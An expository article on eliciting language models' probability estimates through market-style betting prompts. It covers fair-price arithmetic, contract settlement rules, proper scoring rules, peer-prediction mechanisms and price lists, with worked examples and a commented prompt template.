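# Eliciting probability estimates from language models with market-style prompts

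## What a market-style prompt asks a model to do

A market-style prompt tells a language model that it is trading, or betting on, a contract whose payout depends on whether some statement is true. The person who writes the prompt wants a probability. If the model would pay up to 0.62 for a promise of 1 unit, and no more, the price suggests that it treats the statement as 62 percent likely. Here is a complete prompt of this kind:

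> You are a trader in contracts on future events. A YES contract pays 1 unit if the assertion below is true and nothing if it is false. Assertion: "A person will walk on the Moon before 1 January 2030." At what price, between 0 and 1, would you be equally willing to buy or to sell one YES contract? Reply with the price only.

The same assertion fits into a plain question, which mentions no market, bet or payoff:

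> Assertion: "A person will walk on the Moon before 1 January 2030." What is the probability that this assertion is true? Reply with a number between 0 and 1 only.

The plain question yields a stated probability, which the model writes out as such. The market-style prompt yields an implied probability, which the researcher works out from a price, an accepted bet or a stake. With a contract that pays 1 unit the working out is trivial, since the price is already on the scale from 0 to 1. (All prices and probabilities attached to the Moon assertion, here and later, are invented.)

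Prompts in actual studies tend to be longer. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses both a plain question and a trading prompt for the same events. In the plain version, the model reads a description of a case, such as a student who has passed none of her courses, and estimates the probability that she drops out. The trading prompt repeats the description and adds that a trading desk offers a contract on the event at a stated price. The model must then decide whether to buy or pass, and state a probability in the same reply. The amounts are presented differently from those in the Moon prompt but convert easily. A contract that costs 100 and brings a net profit of 500 returns 600 in total, so its price is about 0.167 per unit paid out.

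### Contracts and fair prices

A YES contract pays 1 unit if the assertion is true, and a NO contract pays 1 unit if it is false. Settlement is the decision about which contract pays, made by a stated rule and date. Real exchanges such as Polymarket and Kalshi use the same design. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, describes it in cents, with a winning share paying 100 cents, a losing share paying nothing, and a price of 62 cents implying a probability of 62 percent.

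Why should the price match the probability? Suppose a trader gives the assertion probability p and can buy a YES contract at price q. If the assertion is true she gains 1 − q, and if it is false she loses q. Her expected gain, the average of the two results weighted by how likely she thinks each one, is

p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q.

A trader who puts the probability at 0.62 expects to gain 0.62 × 0.50 − 0.38 × 0.50 = 0.12 units per contract by buying at 0.50, so she should buy. At a price of 0.70, buying would lose 0.08 on average, so she should sell, taking 0.70 now against an expected payout of 0.62. Her fair price is 0.62, the only price at which she expects neither a gain nor a loss from buying or selling.

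Selling a YES contract at price q is equivalent to buying a NO contract at 1 − q, because in both cases the trader gains q if the assertion is false and loses 1 − q if it is true. A YES contract and a NO contract together always pay 1 unit, so their fair prices add up to 1.

The argument holds only for a risk-neutral trader, who cares about the average gain and not how widely the results vary. A cautious person who puts the probability at 0.62 might well refuse to buy at 0.60, because the chance of losing 0.60 matters more to her than an average gain of 0.02. Her highest buying price would then understate her belief.

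The trader must also not know in advance whether she will buy or sell. Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, illustrates this with a dealer in shares who is asked what a share is worth. The dealer has a reason to quote a low price if the customer wants to sell and a high price if the customer wants to buy. If the customer does not reveal whether he wants to buy or sell, the dealer does best to quote what he thinks the share is worth. For the same reason, the Moon prompt is meant to elicit a price at which the model would be equally willing to buy or sell.

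### Ramsey, de Finetti and paid reports

The idea of inferring belief from a betting price comes from Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy, who reached it independently in the 1920s. Ramsey wrote his paper in 1926, but de Finetti published first, in 1930. Ramsey's paper appeared in 1931, after his death. As Gillies recounts, Ramsey defined a degree of belief as the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it, which a bet can express as a number. He rejected defining it as the strength of a feeling of conviction, because people feel almost nothing about the things they are surest of.

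De Finetti defined a person's degree of belief in an event as a betting price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* restates his definition using a bet that returns 1 unit if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Your degree of belief is the one price at which you would take either side of that bet. De Finetti also tried the method out by having his students name betting rates for Italian football matches. He invited the porter, who knew more about football than anyone else there, to join in, and the porter nearly always did best.

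Philosophers have raised several objections to the definition, but experimental economists adopted the method. In *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014) trace the practice of rewarding people for accurate reports to Ramsey's bets, and explain that the rewards are meant to make people take the task seriously and answer truthfully. In his lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods*, Healy (2025) writes that a reward has to outweigh people's motives to state a belief that excuses their own selfish choice or makes them look more confident than they are.

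One method that Schlag and colleagues describe uses the contract above. The subject names the highest price r that she would pay for a YES contract. The experimenter then draws a price z at random, and she buys at z if z is below r. Her answer determines whether she buys but not the price, so she cannot get a bargain by naming a low figure. Suppose again that her belief is 0.62. If she names 0.55, she misses purchases at prices between 0.55 and 0.62, which would have brought an expected gain. If she names 0.70, she also buys at prices between 0.62 and 0.70, at an expected loss. When every z between 0 and 1 is equally likely, her expected gain is 0.62r − r²/2, which is greatest at r = 0.62. The peak is very flat, though, so an answer of 0.70 lowers her expected gain by only 0.0032 units.

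Researchers disagree about whether payment improves even people's answers. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, cite earlier experiments in which paid reports did better than unpaid ones. In their own experiment, students knew the true probability and could win $8, with chances that depended on the probability they reported. An honest report gave the best chance of winning, but reporting 0.7 when the truth was 0.8 lowered that chance by only one percentage point. Students who saw the exact payoffs gave more false reports than those who did not, and their errors tended toward 50 percent. Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021), in *Experimental methods*, reviewed the field and concluded that unpaid answers seem to do as well as those from rather complex paid methods. Healy's slides list results on both sides. Payment tends to reduce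 noise and keeps people from falling back on round answers such as 50 percent, but in one study he cites, the probabilities people gave for an event and its opposite summed to 1 more often when they were not paid.

The economists' case for bets has two parts, and one can hold without the other. The first is the arithmetic of the fair price, which is sound for any risk-neutral trader. The second is the empirical claim that a payoff makes real people report their beliefs more faithfully, and the evidence for it is mixed.

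### How a language model produces the number

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software then draws one token at random according to these token probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. This process is called sampling, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable tokens. Because the draw is random, the same Moon prompt may produce 0.6 on one run and 0.7 on the next. Token probabilities are different from the number the model writes. A model might have a 0.4 probability of writing "0.6" and a 0.3 probability of writing "0.7", but neither probability is its estimate for the Moon assertion. If the prompt asks for "Yes" or "No" instead, researchers can treat the token probability of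 "Yes" as an estimate. Many prompts let the model write out its reasoning before it answers. The model then computes its answer from a text that includes this reasoning, so different lines of reasoning can lead to different prices.

Yamin and colleagues put their plain question to each model five times, each in a fresh context, and averaged the five numbers. In one version they allowed only the answer, and in another they told the model to think step by step first. Answers without reasoning fell on a coarse grid, so about half of all repeated pairs were identical. Setting the temperature to zero would have removed the randomness in the small open models they studied. They kept it at 0.7 because companies serve their commercial models at a temperature users can't see or change.

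### Calibration, coherence and accuracy

A model's probability estimates can be well calibrated but poor in other respects. They are well calibrated if they match how often the assertions turn out true. For example, about 70 percent of the assertions to which the model gives 0.7 should be true. Calibration is a property of many estimates taken together, so a single answer about the Moon cannot be well or badly calibrated.

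A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. To be coherent, a model that gives 0.62 to a Moon walk before 2030 must give 0.38 to no Moon walk by then, and at least 0.62 to a Moon walk before 2035. A trader whose prices break these laws is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets at her own prices that guarantees her a loss. Researchers can test coherence without waiting for 2030, but these tests don't measure whether the estimates fit the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person could be certain of something absurd and still be perfectly coherent.

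Accuracy is how close the probabilities are to what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better, and always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

One model can be more accurate than another but worse calibrated. If 60 of 100 assertions are true, a model that answers 0.6 every time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 0.5. A second model that gives 0.9 to each true assertion and 0.1 to each false one has a far better Brier score, 0.01, but its calibration is worse because the assertions it put at 0.9 came true every time.

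### One model's price and a market's price

In a prediction market, the price comes from many people trading against one another. According to *Evidence Markets* (2026), under standard assumptions this price combines the traders' scattered beliefs into one estimate that updates as they learn more. The benchmark *CruxBench* (2026) relies on such prices being fairly well calibrated. These properties don't carry over to a price that one model writes in reply to one prompt, because there is no one on the other side of the trade and so no better-informed trader to correct the price. Researchers could let several models trade with each other, but the resulting price would reflect the group and its trading rules more than any one model.

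Forecasting for profit has a different aim from finding out what a model estimates. A model that trades to make money should use whatever helps, including the current market price. Levy trained small models on the 512 most heavily traded yes-or-no questions on Polymarket, with the market price as the target. One with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to those prices than Claude Sonnet 3.5, a much larger model. This is a sensible way to build a forecaster, but it would be useless for finding out what an existing model estimates, since the training changes the estimates. Schlag and colleagues make the corresponding point about human subjects, which is that the experimenter wants to know what the subject believes, whether or not it is true. Whether a model's estimates are accurate is a separate question that can be answered only after getting them.

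### A trader without money

In theory, a subject in an economics experiment answers honestly because she wants the money. A language model that answers the Moon prompt has no account, and nobody will pay it in 2030, so its contract, read literally, is worthless. According to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, some philosophers hold that the fair price of a bet measures the probability that the event happens *and* the prize is paid. For a fictional prize, that probability is zero. The model can return a useful price only by treating the payoff as real within the fiction.

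A milder version of the betting account identifies a degree of belief with the price a person regards as fair for a bet, whether or not she ever places it. A model can state such a price as easily as any other number. But asking for that price is then close to asking directly for a probability, which already works well with strong models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), one directly stated probability from the best models had over 90 percent of the predictive power of a belief inferred from many responses.

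*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) compared forecasts made with and without bets of invented money. Three models forecast whether six other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. In the control runs, they answered only yes or no. In the betting runs, they also bet between 1 and 100,000 "LLMCoin" on each forecast at even odds, starting with a million coins and instructed to make their final balance as large as possible. The share of correct forecasts was 79.1 percent without betting and 81.5 percent with it, a difference that chance could explain in a pilot with nine runs on each side. Bet size was more informative about accuracy, as 99 percent of the bets of 40,000 coins or more were correct (168 of 170), compared with 74 percent of the bets of 1,000 coins or fewer.

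The models' stakes thus reflected differences in confidence even though the coins buy nothing. But the control runs never asked for a probability, so the experiment cannot show that the stakes revealed anything a plain question would have missed. The argument from self-interest also doesn't explain the size of the stakes. At even odds, a risk-neutral trader would bet the full 100,000 coins on each of the forecasts it was most sure of until the balance ran out, and the minimum of one coin on the rest. The models staked between 1,001 and 40,000 coins on about four-fifths of their bets, so something other than maximizing the expected balance shaped those stakes. The same doubt applies to a price, because the trader has no money and the payoff is fictional. The market wording may change the model's estimate, or only the form in which the model writes it down.

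## Writing the assertion and the market into the prompt

Although the contract in the prompt is fictional, the model needs to know what would make it pay out. The assertion in the Moon prompt, "A person will walk on the Moon before 1 January 2030", has no start date, so Neil Armstrong's walk in 1969 would literally satisfy it. The prompt also doesn't specify a time zone or who decides whether the walk took place. Two models with the same forecasts about spaceflight could give different prices because they filled these gaps differently, and a researcher would mistake this for a difference in their forecasts.

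### From a loose claim to a contract

Suppose a researcher starts from the remark "People will soon be back on the Moon." She first has to define the event. The remark arguably covers a crew that only orbits the Moon, or one that lands but never opens the hatch. To exclude both, she writes "At least one living person will stand on the surface of the Moon, outside any vehicle". She replaces "soon" with "between 1 December 2026 and 31 December 2029, UTC". Next she names a source, such as the agency or company that flew the mission, as reported by Reuters or the Associated Press. Finally, she specifies that if the source fails, the contract is void, meaning that it settles neither way, and all trades are reversed.

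In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents do this kind of rewriting thousands of times. They instructed the agents to define terms, give a start date and time zone, and name a source that will certainly exist on settlement day, such as a monthly statistic rather than a one-off consultancy report that may never appear. If a word is hard to define, the agent may replace it with something countable, such as "more than 10 missiles within 24 hours" for "war". A second agent then works through a checklist. One check, which any researcher can use, is whether ten people who read the question and the source would broadly agree on the outcome.

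They were building a benchmark, and they told the agents to put quality ahead of faithfulness to the original question and to move numerical thresholds until the outcome was as uncertain as possible. That instruction would do harm when someone wants a model's estimate of a particular claim, because it can replace the claim with a different one. The missile count also changes the claim, though less, because a blockade or a ground invasion could be a war with fewer than ten missiles.

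Real exchanges also trade contracts that differ from the everyday claim. *NASA lands on the moon?*, a page from the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare, describes a contract that looks close to the Moon assertion. The contract pays if an announcement indicates that a manned NASA mission landed on the Moon by 31 December 2029, with NASA as the source. If a Chinese crew walked on the Moon in 2029 and no NASA crew landed, the assertion would be true but the contract would pay nothing. If a NASA crew landed but stayed inside the lander, the contract would pay although the assertion would still be false.

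Researchers who borrow such contracts therefore need the rules as well as the title. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models only the question from each of 3,000 settled Polymarket contracts and asked plainly for a probability. Polymarket settled the contracts under the full rules, so some of the models' errors may come from details missing from the prompts.

The settlement date should also be later than the event's deadline. For a contract on a rocket reaching orbit, Kalshi sets the latest expiration one week after the deadline, with an earlier expiration if the event happens sooner. The extra week allows time for reports of an event on the last evening to arrive.

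Even carefully written contracts sometimes cannot be settled. Bosse and colleagues kept the 1,499 of 14,073 draft questions that passed every check, and an expert then settled 100 of these by hand. Three were void, one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection and two because the named sources did not publish the required figures. The estimated rate of void questions was about 4 percent, compared with about 8 percent at Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions.

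A contract's price depends on what it pays if it is void. Let v be the chance that the contract is void and p the probability that it settles YES if it is not void. If voiding the contract reverses all trades, a buyer at price q expects to gain (1 − v)(p − q), and the fair price is p. If a void contract pays nothing, the fair price falls to (1 − v)p. With p = 0.62 and v = 0.04, YES is worth 0.595 and NO is worth 0.365. These sum to 0.96 rather than 1, so a researcher who forgot the void cases would wrongly call the model incoherent.

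### Truth and settlement

A contract pays on the judge's decision, so its fair price is the probability that the judge settles it YES. This can differ from the probability that the assertion is true. Imagine a judge who errs 5 percent of the time, whichever way the truth lies. If the assertion has probability p, the contract settles YES with probability

0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.9p.

For an assertion with a probability of 0.62, this hardly matters, since the fair price is 0.608. For one with a probability of 0.01, the fair price is 0.059, almost six times the probability that it is true. A trader who was certain that the assertion was false should still pay up to 0.05, because a mistake could lead to a payout. The researcher can undo the effect by subtracting 0.05 from the price and dividing by 0.9, but only if the model allowed for the same error rate. A price of 0.03 would give a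 negative probability, which shows that the model did not allow for that rate.

An error rate of about five percent is realistic for automatic settlement done with some care. Bosse and colleagues used three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to break ties. An expert found four mistakes in 100 settlements, from which the researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 1.6 to 9.8. In two of the four, the agents answered YES where the answer was NO, or the reverse. In the other two, they settled a question that should have been declared void.

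Real judges also don't err equally in both directions. The Gemini agents wrongly judged a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, because they took an absence of search results as a sign that nothing had happened. If a judge misses 10% of true cases and never marks a false case as true, every fair price is 10% too low, so 0.62 becomes 0.558.

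A plain question is about whether the assertion is true, while a contract is about how the market will settle, so the two probabilities can differ even for a model that answers both prompts perfectly. Anyone comparing them should put the same settlement rule in both prompts, or state in both that the settlement will be correct.

### Assertions that may never settle

Some assertions have no source that could settle them, or none that could do so within a useful time. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) lists forecasts about a future we may not live to see and the effects of policies a government did not choose. Many philosophical claims, such as the claim that numbers exist, also belong here.

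Mathematics is a special case because a proof can settle a statement, but people may never find one. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) begin with easier claims in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*. A contract on "Bob will die" can pay when he dies. A contract on "Bob is immortal" can pay at once, with the holder returning the money if he dies. But no finite amount of checking could confirm or refute "there are infinitely many primes". They argue that a market on such a claim often ends up predicting whether someone will prove it.

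A contract's fair price can be far below the model's probability that the assertion is true. Suppose a model gives a conjecture probability 0.95. It gives probability 0.10 to a proof appearing before the deadline if the conjecture is true, and 0.40 to a counterexample appearing by then if it is false. A contract that pays only on proof is worth 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095. Reversing all trades when neither appears raises the fair price to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.05 × 0.40), or about 0.83. This is still below 0.95 because a false conjecture is more likely to be disproved by the deadline than a true one is to be proved.

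Other assertions could settle, but their truth would make the payoff worthless. In Lehmann's example, a manager asks an employee for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter, with payment after the quarter ends. The employee does best to answer zero whatever the risk, because nobody will pay her if the firm fails. For the same reason, the YES price of a contract on a global catastrophe drops toward 0 and the NO price rises toward 1. The two prices still sum to 1, so a coherence check would not detect the bias. A model that imitates a shrewd trader may also imitate this reasoning.

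#### An imagined perfect judge

The simplest remedy is to stipulate in the prompt that a judge who knows the truth will settle the contract, and that a unit is worth the same to the trader whatever the truth turns out to be. This removes the judge's errors, the wait for a proof and the worthless payoff. It assumes that the model accepts these stipulations and that there is a truth for the judge to know. An all-knowing judge might report that there is no fact of the matter about whether eating meat is wrong. If that outcome voids the contract and reverses all trades, the price estimates the probability that eating meat is wrong *given that* there is a fact about it. Some philosophers would put this far higher than the unconditional probability that eating meat is wrong.

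#### Payment on proof

Garrabrant induction, a theoretical method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, runs a market that pays when a theorem prover proves a statement. To keep prices from reflecting only whether a statement can be proved, it counts a trader who holds contracts on both a statement and its negation as owning 1 unit, since exactly one of them is true. The two contracts' prices then sum to 1 even if neither statement is ever proved. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out that the method depends on a chosen formal theory and doesn't readily extend beyond formal logic.

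The paper proposes a game instead. For the claim that some program in an infinite list never stops, the buyer names a program, her opponent names a step, and the contract pays if the program is still running at that step. (In the full version, both may name several at once.) Anyone can check the result. But the price now depends on how well the buyer can play, so a contract on a true claim is cheap if nobody can find the program that proves it. The paper accepts that traders in this market no longer have a reason to bid up to their probability for the claim.

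#### Payment by peers

When the true answer is unavailable, a third family of remedies uses other people's answers instead. *Bayesian markets to elicit private information* (Baillon, 2017) introduced one such method, the Bayesian market, for yes-or-no questions. The traded asset is worth the share of participants who answer yes. Each participant answers and then sees a random price. Those who answered yes may buy at that price, and those who answered no may sell. A trade goes through only if most people on the other side also want to trade.

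The mechanism relies on people treating their own answer as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose those who would truthfully say yes expect 60 percent of answers to be yes, and the others expect 40 percent. At prices between 0.40 and 0.60, both sides expect to profit from trading. For a truthful yes-sayer, the expected profit averages 0.02 units over all possible prices. If she says no instead, she is only allowed to sell, and she would want to sell only above 0.60, where nobody is buying. She therefore does best by answering truthfully, as long as everyone else does. Baillon's proof assumes that participants share the same prior beliefs and that people with the same answer draw the same conclusion about the others. At least four people must take part.

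*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) elicits probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Forecasters report in turn, each seeing all earlier reports, and the market may close at random after any report. Most forecasters are paid according to how much they improved on the previous report. The last forecaster's report is used in place of the true answer because she has seen the most information. The method requires forecasters to be risk-neutral and share a common prior, and their private information must be independent conditional on the true answer. *Collective Intelligence in Science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) proposes a play-money market of this type, combined with a chat, for open scientific hypotheses.

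These assumptions fit language models badly. Copies of one model have no private information, and different models have learned from much of the same text. There is also little evidence that these mechanisms work on people. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 of them and concluded that none can be recommended yet, mainly because participants struggle to understand them. *Follow the money, not the majority* (Baillon, Tereick and Wang, 2025) extends the Bayesian market to events that never resolve. But Lehmann reports that in an experiment by the same researchers, a Bayesian market made answers no more truthful than simply asking.

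A more basic problem is that peer payments are meant to reward honesty, and a model earns nothing. A peer-based contract only changes the model's task from estimating whether the assertion is true to predicting what others will say, so the imagined judge is the better choice for a single model.

### Whether to show a market price

If an exchange already trades the contract, the researcher can put the current price in the prompt. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *Forecasting Future Language*, using 856 Kalshi contracts on whether a company would say a particular word, such as "tariff", in its next earnings call, where managers discuss results with investors. The contracts covered 50 companies and 70 calls between April and December 2025. Kalshi settled them by searching the official transcript for the exact word, which leaves little room for error.

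OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made all the forecasts, using information from at least seven days before the call. The basic prompt cast the model as a financial analyst and asked for its reasoning, a yes or no, and a probability from 0 to 100. Kim and colleagues varied whether the prompt included news articles, the transcript of the previous quarter's call, and the market price.

In another condition, which they call market-conditioned prompting, they asked the model to judge whether the market price was too high, too low or fair, and then give its own final probability. The prompt also included a statement that the market is often right and the instruction "When uncertain, lean toward market price." It still did not include an offer to trade. Finally, they averaged the model's forecast with the market price, using a weight of 0.7 for the market that they had chosen on held-out data. If the market price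 is 45 percent and the model's forecast is 80 percent, the result is 0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 80 = 55.5 percent.

The table gives the results. Calibration error is the average gap between the forecasts and the observed frequencies, after sorting the forecasts into ten bands.

| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration error | Correct yes/no calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, no texts and no price | 0.2635 | 0.1993 | 63.1% |
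| Model with news | 0.2372 | 0.1387 | 66.2% |
| Model with previous transcript | 0.2038 | 0.1105 | 70.0% |
| Model with both texts | 0.1991 | 0.0928 | 70.1% |
| Both texts, price as plain text | 0.1674 | 0.0705 | 74.4% |
| Both texts, market-conditioned prompting | 0.1470 | 0.0514 | 78.2% |
| Market price alone | 0.1402 | 0.0651 | 79.8% |
| Mixture, 70% market price | 0.1392 | 0.0666 | 80.3% |

Without texts or a price, the model did worse than a constant answer of 0.5, which scores 0.25. Adding the price to the prompt improved the score a great deal, and adding instructions to evaluate the price improved it further. Kim and colleagues attribute the second improvement to the model's reasoning about the price. But those instructions also told the model to stay near the price when in doubt. Since the price was the better forecast, deferring to it would also have improved the score. Copying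 the price every time would have scored 0.1402, better than either prompt that included it.

The model was sometimes more accurate than the market. The two favored opposite outcomes in 70 cases, and the market was closer to the actual outcome in 42 of them. But in the 30 of those cases where the market was between 50 and 60 percent, the model was closer in 17. The mixture's Brier score is better than the market's by only 0.001, which is weak evidence of a real improvement because the contracts are clustered in 70 calls and no margin of error is reported.

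The better scores don't show what the model itself estimates. A model that sees a price of 0.64 and answers 0.64 may have reached that figure independently, or it may have had no estimate of its own and repeated the price. Suppose its reply is a weighted average of the price and its own estimate. Separating the two would take at least two replies, from separate runs that show different prices. If the model answers 0.44 when shown 0.30 and 0.74 when shown 0.80, its reply rises by 0.30 when the price rises by 0.50. The price therefore has a weight of 0.6, and the model's own estimate is 0.65. But this method requires invented prices and a formula that the model may not follow, so it is easier to leave the price out.

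Leaving the market price out of the prompt doesn't reduce accuracy either, because the researcher can add it afterwards. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a forecasting system and uses regression to combine its probabilities with market prices. On heavily traded markets, where the price beat the system, the best combination gave the system about a third of the weight and outperformed both. On another benchmark, where the system beat the market, adding the price didn't help. Researchers who add the price after eliciting the probability can measure such weights and keep the model's unassisted estimate. If the model can search the web, they also have to keep it from finding the price there.

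### A commented template

The following prompt puts these choices together for the Moon assertion.

| Line of the prompt | Reason |
|---|---|
| "You trade contracts on whether statements are true. Your only aim is the highest average gain." | A cautious trader's price would fall below her probability. |
| "Today is 1 December 2026." | The model's training text ends earlier, and it needs to know how much time is left. |
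| "Assertion: Between 1 December 2026 and 31 December 2029 (UTC), at least one living person will stand on the surface of the Moon, outside any vehicle." | The start date excludes the Apollo landings, and the last phrase excludes crews who stay inside. |
| "A YES contract pays 1 unit if the assertion is true and nothing if it is false." | A payoff of 1 puts the price directly on the probability scale. |
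| "The contract settles on 31 January 2030, from statements by the agency or company that flew the mission, as reported by Reuters or the Associated Press. Assume that these reports are correct." | The extra month allows for late news, and the last sentence keeps the judge's errors out of the price. If no source could settle the assertion, write "A judge who knows the truth settles the contract." |
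| "If settlement is impossible, all trades are reversed." | The fair prices of YES and NO still sum to 1. |
| "A unit is worth the same to you whatever happens." | The Moon contract hardly needs this, but a contract on a catastrophe does, and identical wording makes prices comparable across assertions. |
| "You do not know what anyone else would pay. Use your own judgement." | The model might otherwise try to guess a market price. |
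| "At what price, between 0 and 1, would you be equally willing to buy or to sell one YES contract? Reply with the price only." | A trader who could be on either side has no reason to shade her price. A series of offers or a stake could replace this line. |

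## Choosing the reply: a price, a series of bets or a stake

The template ends with a request for a price. A researcher could instead offer the contract at a series of prices and note which offers the model accepts, or quote a single price and ask how much the model would stake. If the model gives the Moon assertion a probability of 0.62, all three methods can recover that number, but they rest on different assumptions about how the model trades.

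### Naming a price

The price at which a risk-neutral trader would be equally willing to buy or sell is her probability. If she expects to trade at the price she names, though, she may do better by naming a different one. Suppose she offers to buy at price x, and a seller accepts with probability x. Her expected gain is x(p − x), which is greatest at x = p/2, so with a probability of 0.62 she should bid 0.31. If she is selling, and a buyer accepts with probability 1 − x, she should ask for 0.81. A prompt that ends with "What is your bid?" therefore invites the model to answer with a price below its probability.

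Not telling the trader whether she will buy or sell helps only if she also knows nothing about the other side's opinion. Suppose she puts the probability at 0.62 but thinks her customer puts it at 0.80. If she quotes 0.79, she can expect the customer to buy, which gives her an expected profit of 0.17 per contract. Quoting 0.62 would give her an expected profit of zero. The template therefore specifies that the model has no information about what anyone else would pay.

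Researchers can remove the motive to shade a reported probability by scoring it instead of trading at it. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a reported probability x once the outcome y is known (1 if the assertion is true, 0 if false). Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, call a rule proper if a forecaster who believes p cannot lower her expected penalty by reporting anything other than p. The rule is strictly proper if any other report raises her expected penalty.

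The Brier score, which for a single assertion is (x − y)², is strictly proper. A forecaster who believes p expects the penalty

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = x² − 2px + p = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her report has no effect on the last term, and the squared term is zero only at x = p. If she believes the probability is 0.62, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.2356, and a report of 0.70 raises that penalty by 0.0064.

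Some natural-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty is the plain distance between x and y, the expected penalty is p + (1 − 2p)x, a straight line that falls until x = 1 whenever p is above 0.5. The forecaster who believes 0.62 would expect to lose 0.47 by reporting 0.62 and only 0.38 by reporting 1. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives a stranger example, in which someone draws a ball at random from an urn containing one red, one green and one blue ball. Whichever ball is drawn, a person who gives each colour a probability of one third has a total error of 4/3, while a person who gives every colour a probability of zero has a total error of only 1.

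Writing a proper rule into the prompt may still do more harm than good. In *Belief Elicitation*, a working-paper version of the student experiment described earlier, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson report error rates above 40 percent when people were fully informed of how a proper rule determined their pay. A formula also gives a language model another calculation to get wrong, and the template's wording already defines the fair price without a formula.

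The weakness of asking for a price is that a reader can tell little from one number about how the model understood the task. A reply of 0.31 could be a low estimate of the chance of a Moon walk, or it could come from a model that estimated 0.62 and offered half because it treated the question as haggling. A reply of 0.38 could come from a model that also estimated 0.62 but gave the price of the NO contract.

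### Accepting or refusing a series of bets

Consider a bet that wins r units if the assertion is true and loses 1 unit if it is false. Its expected gain is pr − (1 − p), which is positive when

p > 1/(r + 1).

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* contains a prompt that describes a study with two conditions and asks whether the model would recommend a bet that the first condition has the higher true average outcome. The bet wins 19, 9, 4 or 2 points and always risks 1 point, so the thresholds are 5, 10, 20 and 33 percent. A risk-neutral bettor who accepts the bet when it wins 4 points but refuses when it wins 2 has a probability between 20 and 33 percent. These bets cannot separate an estimate of 40 percent from one of 90 percent, since both exceed every threshold. Bets that risk more than they can win could separate them. For example, a bet that wins 1 point or loses 4 has a threshold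 of 80 percent.

Buying a YES contract at price q risks q to gain 1 − q, so r = (1 − q)/q and the threshold is q itself. Researchers can vary the price, or fix the price and vary the payout. Yamin and colleagues always charge 100, so a contract with a threshold of 0.30 pays out 333.33. They round such amounts to make the prompt readable, then recompute the threshold from the rounded figures. Recomputing is worthwhile because rounding the payout to 300, for example, would raise the threshold to 0.333.

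#### Building the list

For the Moon assertion, a simple list has 19 prices from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The researcher puts each price into a separate prompt, with this in place of the template's last line:

> One YES contract costs 0.60. Would you buy one at this price, or pass? Reply BUY or PASS.

If the model buys at every price up to 0.60 and passes from 0.65 upward, the midpoint between those two prices, 0.625, serves as the implied probability. A binary search needs fewer prompts. It starts at 0.50, moves to 0.75 or 0.25 depending on the answer, and narrows the range to about 0.03 after five answers. But a single stray answer at the start confines the rest of the search to the wrong half. It is safer to use a coarse list of prices, followed by a finer list around the point where the model switches.

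Healy (2020) shows in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects* that naming a price is a shortcut for completing a list of choices. (BDM is the random-price method from the first section, named after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak.) His example is a list of 2,000 choices between a cheeseburger and an amount of money that rises from $0.01 to $20. The experimenter picks one row at random and gives the subject whatever she chose there, so a false answer on any row could only get her the option she likes less. She will presumably switch from burger to money only once, so she can save time by naming the amount at which she switches, which is her price.

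People sometimes answer a row differently when it appears in the full list than when it appears alone. Healy describes an experiment he ran with Alexander Brown in which subjects reported truthfully when each row had its own screen and the order was random, but not when all rows were on one screen. He still recommends the single list for most experiments, because asking people every row separately takes too long. Separate prompts take little time with a language model, and each starts in a fresh context, so an earlier answer cannot influence a later one.

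#### Removing the trader's attitude to risk

A cautious trader stops buying at a price below her probability, and a list of prices has the same bias. Healy's version for beliefs avoids it by replacing the price with a lottery. On each row, the subject chooses between $20 if the event happens and a stated chance of $20, which rises from 1 to 100 percent down the list. For the Moon assertion, one row could offer a YES contract or a ticket with a 60 percent chance of paying 1 unit. Both options pay 1 unit or nothing, so any trader, cautious or bold, should take the one more likely to pay. The method still assumes that the subject never prefers a worse gamble to a better one and that she treats the event as having a probability.

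*Belief Elicitation Using Binary-Choice Lists* proves that, under broad conditions, lists of two-way choices require the same assumptions as scoring rules or weaker ones. They also have experimental support. In *Belief Elicitation with a Synchronized Lottery Choice Menu*, Holt and Smith gave people a task with a correct answer under the laws of probability. A two-stage menu of lottery choices produced more correct answers and smaller average errors than a Brier-type score or the random-price method.

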